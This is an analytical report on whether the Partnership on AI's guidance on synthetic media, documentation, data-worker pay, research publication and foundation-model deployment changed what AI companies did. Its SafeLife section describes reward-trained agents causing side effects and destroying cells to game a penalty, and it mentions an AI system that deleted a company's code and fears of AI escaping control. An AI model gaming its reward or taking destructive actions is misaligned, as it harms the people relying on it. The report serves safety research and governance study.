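Much of the framework concerns disclosure, which can be direct or indirect. Direct disclosure is something the audience can see or hear, such as a label or a spoken notice. Indirect disclosure, such as a C2PA signature, is embedded in the file and needs software to read it. The table lists some of the main requests in *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) and how well an outsider could check each one.

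| Who | What the framework asks | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of tools | Make "best efforts" to build in indirect disclosure; publish rules on how people may use the tools | Whether rules exist and whether files carry a readable signal, but not how hard the company tried |
| Creators | Disclose synthetic elements; be open about how they obtained the consent of people shown | Whether a known synthetic work has a label and an account of consent |
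| News organisations | Label synthetic media clearly; act promptly after unknowingly spreading harmful examples | Labels and published corrections |
| Social media platforms | Disclose users' synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it; act promptly on harmful content they know about | Whether a fake has a label, but not what the platform had detected or knew |

The last row shows how hard it would be to prove a breach. Suppose a researcher finds an unlabelled deepfake that has been on TikTok for a week. Under the framework, TikTok should have disclosed the fake only if it had confidently detected it, and only TikTok knows whether it had. A platform with poor detection would therefore have fewer duties than one with good detection, though the framework also asks platforms to use reasonable methods to find harmful material.

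Outside experts doubted from the start that the framework would change much. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review (2023) that "voluntary guidelines and principles rarely work". He pointed out that companies outside the framework, such as Stability AI, which makes the open-source image generator Stable Diffusion, could still let people create abusive images. He wanted watermarks to be compulsory, and he wanted Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, all partners, to ban from their clouds and app stores any service that lets people make sexual deepfakes of others without consent.

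Others objected to what the framework left out. Daniel Leufer of Access Now said it didn't ask companies to keep toxic material out of their generators' training data. Ilke Demir, a researcher at Intel, said the listed harms didn't include a model that draws only white people. If these critics were right, a company could follow every recommendation and still cause serious harm.

### What the supporters reported

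The Partnership published the first case studies in March 2024. Ten came from the first supporters and one, on elections, came from the Partnership. That November, it released a second set focused on direct disclosure (Partnership on AI, 2024).

D-ID credited the framework most strongly. The company had animated images of murdered victims of domestic violence so that they appeared to tell their stories. The victims could not consent, so D-ID went to their families, who helped write the scripts. In the Partnership on AI's *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*, D-ID's Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech said the framework had guided the company in working with the families, experts on domestic violence and a law firm. She was reporting that D-ID used the framework, and if her account is right, the framework may also have changed what the company did. But her account appeared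 in a press release celebrating the framework.

Two broadcasters made opposite decisions about using AI to hide people's identities. The BBC used it to replace the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. The narrator explained this at the beginning, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. CBC News considered using AI software to hide a source's identity but decided against it, partly because audiences were not yet familiar with the technology and partly because the supplier had not taken enough responsibility for its risks.

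Both decisions seem careful and both fit the framework, so it is hard to say what the framework added. CBC's director of journalistic standards, George Achi, attributed the refusal to the broadcaster's own standards, which would presumably have applied even if the Partnership had published nothing.

For several large companies, the timing is evidence against a strong effect. Adobe said the framework "aligns with" its existing commitment and gave as the example its provenance labels, a project it had launched more than three years before the framework appeared. The Partnership's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media* introduced Microsoft's case, which was about showing provenance details to users of the professional network LinkedIn. Microsoft had helped found C2PA in 2021. Both companies were applying a technology they had helped invent, and their role in inventing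 it was one reason the framework recommended it.

OpenAI (2024) began its case study on marking DALL·E images by stating that it had "long been a proponent" of disclosing the use of AI. According to Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*, OpenAI applied the framework's guidance on being open about the limits of its tools by releasing a detector for DALL·E images in phases. But OpenAI had already withdrawn a detector for AI-written text because it was not accurate enough, and that experience alone could have made the company more cautious the second time. The Logic's *Generative AI content is flooding the internet* presented OpenAI's case as a sign that disclosure was still a work in progress.

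TikTok's Justin Erlich said that the company was applying the framework's insights to its labelling, its detection technology and a switch that lets creators declare that they used AI. Anyone with the app can see the switch, but it is hard to verify why TikTok built it, because platforms had several reasons to act. The European Union was writing disclosure rules into its AI Act at the time, and the White House had obtained promises on labelling from leading AI companies in July 2023.

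In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), two of the Partnership's staff, examined the first eleven case studies and acknowledged their limits. The template was so open-ended that one organisation could describe its general policy while another discussed a single hard decision, although the Partnership pushed for more detail. Synthesia gave examples of misleading videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency that it had stopped customers from making. Other supporters only acknowledged that creative freedom and safety can conflict. Leibowicz and Cardona doubted that voluntary case studies would get companies to share enough of their difficult decisions.

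They also granted that critics are often right to suspect companies of using voluntary rules to hold off regulation. They wrote that the Partnership could not force supporters to follow the guidance, but it could enforce the duty to report. Those reports give outsiders something to question.

Even a company that reported could leave important choices unexplained. According to the Partnership's own case study, DALL·E refused to depict public figures such as Barack Obama. This prevents some political deception but also blocks satire. Leibowicz and Cardona called on OpenAI and companies with similar filters to explain how they had weighed preventing deception against allowing satire.

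The cases do show the organisations influencing the framework. WITNESS proposed an amendment encouraging creators to seek consent when they use a real person's likeness. Leibowicz and Cardona listed this among the changes they were considering for later versions, along with advice on depicting people who are dead or missing and a clearer threshold for how synthetic an edited image must be to need a label. These revisions would improve the guidance, but they don't show that anyone follows it.

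### What participants said in interviews

Leibowicz's interview study offers a different kind of evidence, because the interviewees spoke anonymously and had no product to promote. She did the research as a doctoral student at the University of Oxford while working full time for the Partnership, where she had led the Deepfake Detection Challenge and the framework.

She first reviewed those two projects and wrote her questions from their common themes. She then held 23 hour-long interviews, following a set of topics but leaving room to pursue whatever came up. Finally, she attached short descriptions to passages in the transcripts and grouped these into broader themes.

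Thirteen interviewees came from organisations that had taken part in at least one of the projects: seven from industry, three from the media and three from civil society. Leibowicz gave priority to people who had worked on both. Several others declined because of employer restrictions. The remaining ten interviewees were policymakers, six in North America and four in Europe, whom she found through referrals. They had not worked on either project, and she included them partly because they might be more critical.

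Participants valued the Partnership's distance from any single company but did not think it was fully independent. One person from civil society said it was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", with "just enough distance" to be useful. The same person thought the Partnership knew it would lose its purpose if it did too much for industry. The Partnership's accounts are consistent with this view of its independence.

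Interviewees from every sector described corporate incentives as a major obstacle. An industry participant had come to realise "how loud money is" in decisions about synthetic media, and was surprised that companies struggled to reach even minimal agreement. A media participant said that broadcasters and platforms closely guard every part of the screen, which makes it hard to agree on a standard label. Several people thought that trust between individuals could help, because someone who has worked with the same people for years may stop reciting an employer's position. But building trust takes time, and the rush to make policy after ChatGPT launched in 2022 had left less time for it.

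One industry participant called voluntary guidance an important first step towards agreement, which lawmakers could then use. A policymaker said that companies love voluntary standards because they can claim to comply and nobody enforces anything. Someone in industry who had worked on voluntary commitments said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind", though they did reveal the motives of those who signed. Many interviewees agreed that voluntary guidance could inform regulation but not replace it.

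The criticism deserves some weight, and the favourable comments less, because people were speaking to a Partnership employee whom many knew professionally, so they had reason to be polite. Leibowicz also acknowledged that people who had joined these projects probably valued such work already, and that her own career reflected the same belief. She reported that the Partnership had no editorial control over the study.

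The study was about how such governance works and didn't measure whether each company changed. Some interviewees suggested that the Partnership could bring about change by emboldening participants to argue for better practices at their own organisations, as Lyons had hoped it would. An employee who wins such an argument may never mention the Partnership in public, so the published cases could understate its influence.

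### Documentation and the ABOUT ML pilots

ABOUT ML (Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles) is the Partnership's project on documenting AI systems. It recommends that developers record details such as what data they trained a model on, what they designed it for and where it fails.

According to the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Origin Story*, the ABOUT ML project followed discussions among Hanna Wallach, Meg Mitchell, Jenn Wortman Vaughan and Timnit Gebru, whose research included two influential documentation formats, "datasheets" for datasets and "model cards" for models. A company that publishes a model card may therefore be following their original research rather than the Partnership.

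The White House cited ABOUT ML in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which shows that officials found it useful but not that companies did. To gather evidence from practice, the Partnership ran three pilots. *Documentation for Better Transparency* (Tanjaya, 2024) summarises these pilots, which were with Biologit, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring the safety of medicines; the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid; and Intuit, a large financial software company. None of the Partnership's founding companies took part.

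In workshops, each team mapped who produced which documents and when, and its members answered short surveys about obstacles and costs. In all three organisations, many team members struggled to keep documents up to date. One Biologit employee said staff often wrote them long after a release, if they remembered at all. At the United Nations office, information was scattered across Google Drive, Slack and email. Intuit's team had trouble getting details from the people who owned the data and models, and hoped to gather everything in one in-house system.

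Participants in all three pilots rated the time required as high and the direct financial cost as low, which suggests that staff need protected hours more than new software. This also helps explain why a company might endorse documentation and then neglect it.

The pilot teams reported using ABOUT ML, but only to examine their own habits and identify what to improve. This is an earlier step than adopting the recommendations across an organisation. Biologit already wanted to lead its field in transparency and Intuit was already trying to automate its documentation, so neither needed persuading, though the guidance may have helped them do these things better.

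### DeepMind and the workers who label data

The best evidence that companies changed what they did concerns people who prepare data for AI through tasks such as labeling images and checking software's answers. Many of them work in poor conditions, far from the companies that use the results. On some online platforms, a client can reject a large batch of finished tasks at once, and the workers may lose their pay and get lower ratings.

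In 2021 the Partnership published recommendations on how companies should treat data enrichment workers, and DeepMind spent about a year putting them into practice. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022), written for the Partnership, describes the process. Partnership staff and a DeepMind team reviewed the company's existing methods, drafted new rules, collected comments from researchers, lawyers and security specialists, and tried the rules with two research teams. DeepMind then introduced the rules across the company.

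DeepMind's new guidelines asked researchers to pay every worker more than the local living wage, run a small trial before each project, choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions, and keep in regular contact with them. DeepMind also prohibited mass rejections without a reason and required payment for workers' time unless there was clear evidence of fraud. It would use only suppliers whose workers received cash, not vouchers.

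A review group had to assess each project. Researchers with a strong justification could request exceptions to some guidelines, but not to the requirements to pay a living wage and give workers a way to contact them about problems. These requirements are much more definite than "best efforts". Someone with access to the pay records could check whether a team had broken them.

DeepMind previously had no specific rules of this kind. Its existing ethics review was for research participants, who can leave a study freely, and it did not suit people whose pay depends on finishing a task. The company turned to the Partnership's paper because it found no established standard. Some researchers worried about the extra cost and time, so not everyone at DeepMind already wanted the changes.

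However, DeepMind's own responsibility team was already leading an effort to write guidelines for this work, and its leaders expected clear rules to save researchers' time and produce better data. The company would probably have adopted some rules without the Partnership. The Partnership's most likely contribution was making those rules more favourable to workers and getting them ready sooner. That would still be a change in what DeepMind did, but a smaller one than persuading a reluctant company to adopt rules.

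The platforms also limited how well the rules worked in practice. Some revealed only the country where a worker lived, so researchers used a national average for the living wage, which could be too low for someone in an expensive city. Privacy restrictions and limited messaging tools made regular contact with workers difficult.

The effect on the workers is less clear. The team behind the changes interviewed and surveyed the researchers who tested them, and the researchers' early feedback was generally positive. But Jindal wrote that the ultimate impact on workers was difficult to assess so soon, and that the Partnership still hoped to hear from the workers themselves.

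DeepMind was more confident. *Best practices for data enrichment* (Paterson and Hawkins, 2022), published on its website, presented the rules as practices the company had developed jointly with the Partnership. In an entry for a catalogue of AI tools run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, DeepMind wrote that the practices had "enhanced the experience" of the people doing the tasks. The Partnership did not go that far in its own case study, though DeepMind's claim may be true.

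### How high the evidence reaches

According to published reports, a good number of organisations, including OpenAI, TikTok, Microsoft and DeepMind, have used the Partnership's work. Critics in 2020 had less evidence available. It is also more likely than not that the Partnership changed what DeepMind required of its researchers.

There is little independent evidence that companies used the Partnership's guidance. The case studies, the pilots and the account of DeepMind all came from the companies, the Partnership or both. Outsiders can confirm visible features, such as TikTok's switch, but not the practices that matter most to workers or to victims of deepfakes. DeepMind could provide some of this evidence by letting an independent researcher compare its payments with local living wages and interview the workers. Platforms could publish how much synthetic media they detect, as the 2022 draft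 of the framework had called for.

In its 2025 recommendations, the Partnership on AI advised organisations to publish regular compliance reports, audit themselves and "consider third-party verification for high-stakes applications".

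## What the Safety-Critical AI working group did, 2018–2022

The guidance on synthetic media and data workers dealt with products and jobs that already existed. Some of the Partnership's early supporters worried more that future AI systems, much more capable than those of 2016, might escape their makers' control or cause disasters. Only a few companies could afford to build such systems, hardly any government was paying attention, and the companies' leading researchers were already talking to one another at the Partnership. If those researchers became more cautious, their employers might too. Few of them spelled out this reasoning in full, but it fits what the supporters wrote and did.

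### Early hopes

In 2016, Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, called it "encouraging" that the industry was creating a forum for sharing best practices. Conn published Bostrom's comment on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce extreme risks from technology. The Partnership had asked outsiders for their reactions, so their politeness isn't surprising. Bostrom said that AI would transform society but didn't mention disasters.

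Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute joined the Partnership in May 2017. According to the Oxford Martin School's *FHI joins leading tech firms in AI safety mission* (2017), the institute's researchers would work on safety-critical AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also joined, and the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence joins international coalition* expressed hope that membership would bring "new allies".

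The Partnership's 2017 tax return, in ProPublica's collection, lists Dario Amodei as a director. He had been the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of technical problems, but he was on the board only briefly and had little time to influence the Partnership.

Belfield (2020), of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explained in *Activism by the AI Community* why people like these expected companies to listen. He argued that AI researchers had unusual bargaining power because companies were competing for a small supply of them, and that researchers also had access to executives and politicians. He called the Partnership "especially notable" among the organisations that had grown out of this community.

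However, the clearest change of corporate policy in Belfield's paper came from Google employees. In April 2018, 3,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, Google's work for the US Department of Defense, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. Belfield credited the Partnership only with bringing members together and exploring best practices.

He also questioned how long the influence would last, since the subject would become less novel and more political. He quoted two anonymous Google employees who were tired of opposing one project at a time, which they called "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Their complaint was a good argument for a permanent institution, as long as it could affect what companies did.

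### A broad charter

The Safety-Critical AI working group first met in May 2018 at Microsoft in San Francisco. Its co-chairs were Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Ashish Kapoor, a principal researcher at Microsoft, according to the Partnership on AI's *“Safety-Critical AI” Working Group launches in San Francisco*.

The group's charter, the Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI*, described an "urgent short-term question" of how to make AI behave safely in fields such as medicine and transport, including when someone attacks it. It also covered the longer-term question of how to keep more capable systems predictable and in line with the needs and ethics of the people they affect. The charter suggested best practices, datasets, benchmarks, test environments and contests as possible products. It did not address whether a company should ever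 hold back from building a system.

Eckersley soon joined the Partnership's staff, and in 2019 he was its highest-paid employee. He and Carroll Wainwright, a research scientist there, built the kind of benchmark the charter had proposed.

### SafeLife

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect points. A robot that earns points only for fetching a cup may knock over a vase on the way, because it loses no points for the damage. Programmers could subtract points for broken vases, but they can't list everything a robot might break.

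Earlier researchers had mostly studied such side effects in small, handmade test worlds, where an agent could learn the right behaviour for one layout. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a world that generates new levels automatically and in which small disturbances can spread.

The world is a grid based on Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which every square is either alive or dead. At each step, three rules apply, counting all eight surrounding squares as neighbours:

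- A dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes to life.
- A live square with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies.
- Every other square stays as it is.

The agent moves around the grid and can add or remove live cells next to it. It earns one point for each red cell it removes, three for each live cell it creates on a blue target, and one for reaching the exit. It loses the points for a cell if that change is later reversed. Formally, if V(s) is the point value of a board s, the reward for a step that turns s into s′ is V(s′) − V(s). Green cells don't affect the score, and the test is whether the agent leaves them alone.

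SafeLife measures side effects by comparing the board after the agent finishes a level with the same level run for the same number of steps without an agent. It runs each board for another 1,000 steps and calculates how often each square contains a green cell. It then finds the smallest total change that turns one pattern into the other. Creating or deleting a cell counts as 1, and moving a cell d squares counts as tanh(d/5), which is close to 0 for a short move and close to 1 for a long one.

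Suppose an agent has to remove five red cells and leave. The board has 20 green cells in stable patterns, including a two-by-two block on the shortest route to the exit. A careful agent walks around the block, while a careless one deletes two of the block's cells to get through, and both score six points. The two remaining cells then have only one live neighbour each, so they die as well. The damage is 4, or 0.2 after dividing by the 20 green cells at risk.

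If the agent had deleted only one cell and moved on, the block would have repaired itself, because the empty square would have had three live neighbours. Shifting the whole block one square sideways would have scored only about 0.76 before the division. Lasting destruction therefore scores much worse than a small rearrangement.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents only to score points. They trained others with a penalty for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level, apart from the agent's goals and its own position. They then tested the agents ten times on each of 100 fixed levels per task type. Yellow cells in the table belong to patterns that grow at random and score about 0.1 even if no agent touches them.

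| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Share of task completed | Side effects on green cells | Side effects on yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static board | 0 | 48% | 0.35 | – |
| | 1 | 42% | 0.21 | – |
| | 2 | 27% | 0.13 | – |
| Remove patterns, static board | 0 | 76% | 0.27 | – |
| | 1 | 70% | 0.19 | – |
| | 2 | 53% | 0.10 | – |
| Remove patterns, random growth | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
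| | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The penalty made agents safer but less useful on static boards. On boards with random growth, agents also learned to wipe out new yellow cells as they appeared, because the penalty counted natural growth as a change from the starting position.

Comparing the board with what would happen if the agent stopped acting at that moment has a different flaw, which Wainwright and Eckersley illustrated with a self-driving car. The car might stop steering because that would count as the least disruptive choice.

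They claimed only that SafeLife was a way to measure progress on the problem, not a solution to it, and other researchers used it. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used it to test agents that had to preserve their ability to pursue a second goal, in the hope that this would make them more careful in general. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also used SafeLife as a test.

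This was a respectable result for a small team, but there is no public evidence that a leading developer used SafeLife to decide whether to train or release a system. The companies' most capable models were soon language models, which a grid game could not test directly. The underlying problem has since become more practical. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a case in which a general-purpose AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

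### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020, collects failures that have already happened, whereas SafeLife was a test for future systems. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes the database's purpose as giving the field a shared memory, so that companies stop repeating one another's mistakes. The Partnership sponsored the project, and Sean McGregor worked with the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit partner.

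His main model was aviation, where investigators record accidents and near-accidents in a shared database. Deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because of such records. In aviation, an event is an accident if it causes death or substantial damage, and an incident if it only makes an accident much more likely. The AI database calls both incidents. The Partnership on AI's *Response to the National Institute of Standards and Technology Request for Information* (2021) defines an AI incident as a situation in which AI "caused, or nearly caused, real-world harm".

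The editors give each incident a number and gather news articles and other public reports under it. Incident 1 concerned unsuitable videos that YouTube Kids recommended to children. Incident 3, on the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, had 18 reports by late 2020. McGregor imagined a social network preparing to launch automatic translation. Its risk officer would search the database and find that a system had once turned a man's "good morning" into "attack them", which led to his arrest. The officer could then make sure users knew they were reading a machine translation.

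The design avoids judgements that the Partnership's members would disagree about. Incidents originally had no titles, partly because companies and non-profits would have struggled to agree on them, and different groups can classify the same incident in their own way. McGregor had seen such disagreement in 2018, when a working group considered endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition. The group gave up because members disagreed about whether anyone should improve the technology for use on people at all. He described such debates as both a great weakness of the Partnership and its greatest asset.

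The database began with more than 1,000 reports. By September 2024 it had more than 3,300, from 1,200 websites, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) counted 874 separate incidents on 13 January 2025. In 2022 the database moved from the Partnership to a separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative.

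The AI Incident Database has lasted best of the group's three main projects. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) described it as an increasingly common resource for research and governance, and proposed software to help its editors match new reports to old incidents. But McGregor had built it largely for product managers, risk officers and engineers. Wei and Heim found that it and similar databases lacked industry support, and that most of its top contributors came from civil society.

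The database is seriously limited because its editors depend mainly on what journalists and others have made public, whereas aviation investigators can examine flight data. If a model behaves dangerously inside a laboratory and nobody outside hears about it, the database can't record the incident, even though people worried about advanced AI would want to know about such near misses.

Wei and Heim noted that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted rules requiring companies to report certain problems with general-purpose AI to the authorities. The Partnership could only invite companies to report problems.

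### The dispute over GPT-2

The group's third project dealt most directly with companies' decisions about release. It grew out of an argument over GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). It withheld the three larger versions for fear that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse.

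Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and making its work harder to check, according to CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*. Lawfare reported that critics suggested OpenAI rename itself "ClosedAI". People working on AI policy were mostly more favourable, because they wanted the field to practise caution before the stakes were higher.

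In early March, the Partnership and OpenAI invited members of the AI community to a dinner to discuss the problem. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) reports that the guests played the review board of an imaginary company and had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough, such as software that finds security flaws. Many concluded that it was easier to prevent misuse when designing a project than after finishing it. They also realised that delaying publication might gain only months, because another laboratory could publish similar work.

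An informal survey of 20 researchers found no agreement about openness. One group favoured openness in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing work within trusted circles. But Leibowicz and colleagues found a consensus that if the field restricted openness, laboratories should follow common rules.

The Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* gave the familiar reason for common rules, that a less careful rival can take advantage when one company delays. It also warned that a company may use safety as an excuse to keep commercial secrets. Computer security researchers usually warn a software maker privately before publishing a flaw, but this practice is hard to apply to AI. For example, when a new technique makes fake videos convincing, the weakness is in human eyesight, and nobody can issue a fix for that.

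OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse. Discussions about publication norms had also helped make OpenAI more confident about releasing the larger models. The paper added that some partners were already trying out processes based on the Partnership's work, and cited Salesforce's decision to publish its own language model, CTRL, as an example.

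The Partnership may therefore have slightly influenced two release decisions. But it did not prompt OpenAI's initial caution, since the company had withheld the larger models before the dinner.

### Six recommendations and one prominent user

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) followed two years of meetings and made six recommendations. Several people concerned with advanced AI gave feedback, including Belfield, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

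1. Researchers should report what their work contributes, why they did it, what consequences it might have and how much computing power it used.
2. They should make discussion of possible harms a normal part of research.
3. Research leaders should review possible harms early, including when choosing projects.
4. They should praise researchers who identify such harms.
5. Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences.
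6. They should send risky papers to a separate panel, which could suggest ways of reducing the danger, such as removing details or releasing the work in stages.

The amount of discussion should depend on the size of the advance. A small improvement might need one sentence and a citation, while a breakthrough would need much more. Separating the last two recommendations is sensible, because authors who expect frankness to get their paper rejected have a reason to hide the worst risks.

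The Partnership also acknowledged that researchers might treat the process as a formality or gain a false sense of security, and that companies might discuss minor problems to distract from risks in their main business. The biggest gap was the lack of rules for deploying products, which the Partnership left to later work even though it acknowledged that in AI there was often no clear line between publishing research and launching a product.

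The Partnership on AI's *Safety Critical AI* page mentions a Nature Machine Intelligence editorial that endorsed the recommendations. The endorsement is weaker support than it seems, because the Partnership had thanked Liesbeth Venema of the same journal for a significant contribution to the paper.

The best evidence of influence is OPT-175B, a language model that Meta built to match OpenAI's GPT-3 and released in May 2022. *OPT* (2022), the technical paper, cites the Partnership's recommendations for individual researchers, along with government guidance, as the basis for disclosing how Meta trained the model. Meta published its code, the amount of computing power it had used, and a daily logbook recording equipment failures and improvised fixes. It gave approved researchers access to the full model under a non-commercial licence.

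This is stronger evidence than a citation, because outsiders can read the logbook. Susan Zhang, one of the lead researchers, also said in the Partnership on AI's *Recommendations in Practice* that her team had been fortunate to have the guidance. The connection was partly personal, since Y-Lan Boureau had given feedback on the Partnership's paper and later advised Meta on releasing OPT-175B responsibly. Joelle Pineau, who spoke for Meta in the same article as Zhang, was on the Partnership's board that year.

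It is less clear that Meta would have acted differently without the guidance. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) presented the release as part of the company's existing commitment to open science. The Partnership probably affected what the team documented more than whether it released the model.

As far as the public record shows, the guidance did not lead Meta to hold anything back either. According to the technical paper, OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 and was "premature for commercial deployment". Meta chose not to apply known methods to reduce these problems because its main aim was to replicate GPT-3. Meta restricted access to the model to prevent misuse, but it credited the Partnership only for the disclosures Meta made.

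In all three cases that Meta or OpenAI linked to this project, the company published its model. The Partnership thought openness was right for most research, so these releases don't mean the guidance failed. But people who had joined hoping to slow down a dangerous project could not point to any project that a leading developer had stopped, or any training run it had changed, because of the working group.

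A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's servers before releasing the model itself. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reported that the model leaked 12 days later. A company that wants time to study misuse therefore has to protect its model from theft as well as delay publication.

Meta later wrote that it was working with the Partnership on norms for "when and how to release these models". In December 2022 the Partnership formed a steering committee to write guidance on large models, including the deployment rules that its 2021 paper had left out.

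## The 2023 guidance for large models and its reach among leading developers

Employees of the leading developers helped write the guidance that the new steering committee oversaw. The guidance was the Partnership's best opportunity to influence how companies handle frontier models.

### Who wrote it

The committee guided the project, and a separate working group drafted the guidance after a workshop that IBM co-hosted in April 2023. The Partnership on AI said in 2023 that the committee's members came from the ACLU, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, and research centres in Canada, the United States and Britain. More than 40 institutions took part in the project in some way, according to *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the web page with the finished text.

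That page names 15 members of the working group. Eight worked for companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two were on the Partnership's staff, and the other five came from research and policy institutes, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute. None of the 15 came from a campaign group, although the ACLU's Esha Bhandari sat on the steering committee.

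The Partnership never had this kind of access to developers in its earlier safety projects. But it told readers not to take the guidance as representing the views of the contributors or their organisations, so a company could let an employee contribute without agreeing to follow the guidance.

The Partnership on AI (2023) released the guidance in London on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit, and took comments until 15 January 2024. Madhulika Srikumar, who led the work, said it bridged "different outlooks on risks" among AI scientists and people who work on AI ethics. The guidance covers the dangerous abilities of future systems and present-day harms such as bias and underpaid data work. Before praising it, Bhandari said that "we urgently need updated regulation".

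### Three levels of capability, four kinds of release

The guidance is for model providers, the organisations that train foundation models. A provider makes two choices on the website and receives a list of guidelines to match. The first choice is the model's level of capability:

1. **Specialised:** a model for one narrow task with little potential for harm, such as generating music.
2. **Advanced:** most chatbots and image generators, with GPT-4 as an example, plus some narrow models in risky fields such as biology.
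3. **Frontier:** a general-purpose model that is significantly more capable than the current state of the art.

A provider that is unsure should choose the higher level.

The second choice is the kind of release. With open access, anyone can obtain the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With restricted access, people use the model through a service that the provider controls. In closed development, only the organisation and a few outside testers can use the model. A research release demonstrates an idea and would need much more work before anyone could sell it.

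Most guidelines have "baseline" practices, the suggested minimum, and "recommended" ones that go further. To protect a frontier model from theft, for instance, the baseline includes hiring or assigning people to try to break in, and the recommended practices include paying outsiders who report security flaws.

The guidance contains 22 guidelines, and only a frontier model with restricted access is subject to all of them. Thirteen apply to a frontier research release and 10 to a specialised open model. The guidance has no list for a frontier model with open access. The Partnership advises providers to begin with staged releases and restricted access, and to consider opening such a model only once they have demonstrated adequate safeguards.

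That advice was the part most likely to require a company to give something up, and it depended on a loose definition. In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the first frontier-level open-source model. If it was a frontier model by the Partnership's definition, Meta should have restricted access first. But the model roughly matched its best rivals without clearly surpassing them, and the guidance uses Llama as an example of the advanced level. Meta could reasonably have classified the model as advanced, although the rule about doubtful cases favors treating it as frontier.

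### A frontier model that stays inside the company

In November 2024 the Partnership published checklists for three situations and introduced them in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024). One is for frontier models that a company keeps to itself or builds into its products without releasing them. The Partnership expected this practice to become more common.

The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* has a checklist of eight guidelines for a company that is training a model more capable than any on the market and plans to use it only to write its own software and run its own experiments.

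Before training, the company should forecast what the model will be able to do and what might result. It should start with a smaller version, test it, deal with the risks it finds and update the forecast. Security has to be in place from the start, including tests of whether someone could steal the model or corrupt its training data. The company should also set up a way of managing risk, such as an independent safety board, and write rules on when not to release a model.

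Before using the model, the company should have reviewers from several fields test it for unfairness, harmful outputs and new kinds of risk. It should also arrange red-teaming, in which people, including independent experts, deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It should try the model in a limited, experimental setting before full use, then "address identified risks" and adjust its plans.

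The checklist for in-house models has no guidelines specific to the stage when the model is in everyday use. The checklist for restricted access has four, which cover monitoring the model, reporting incidents, deciding when to suspend or retire it, and working towards common standards for transparency reports. The two remaining guidelines for in-house models apply at every stage and cover the treatment of data workers and the model's environmental effects.

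The Partnership may have assumed that a model without outside users can do little harm outside the company. That assumption is reasonable for a program that only sorts documents, but much less convincing for one that can run code on the company's computers.

The developer also has to make the hardest decisions without help. If its model finds and exploits a serious flaw in widely used software in six of ten trials, the developer should address the risk, but the Partnership doesn't say what success rate would be too high. Nor does it specify whether a safety board can overrule the chief executive, or whether the developer must tell anyone. The developer could add a filter, decide that it had dealt with the problem, carry on, and still be following the checklist.

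The checklist also has editing errors. Its cover is labeled for closed development, but the definition inside is for restricted access. It refers to guidance "below" on public reporting, but no such guidance follows. The website's list for the same situation recommends a "safety case", a written explanation of why a model is safe enough to develop, but the checklist omits it. These are probably copying mistakes, but a safety case is one of the most demanding ideas in the guidance, and a developer relying on the checklist alone would miss it.

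### Looking for users

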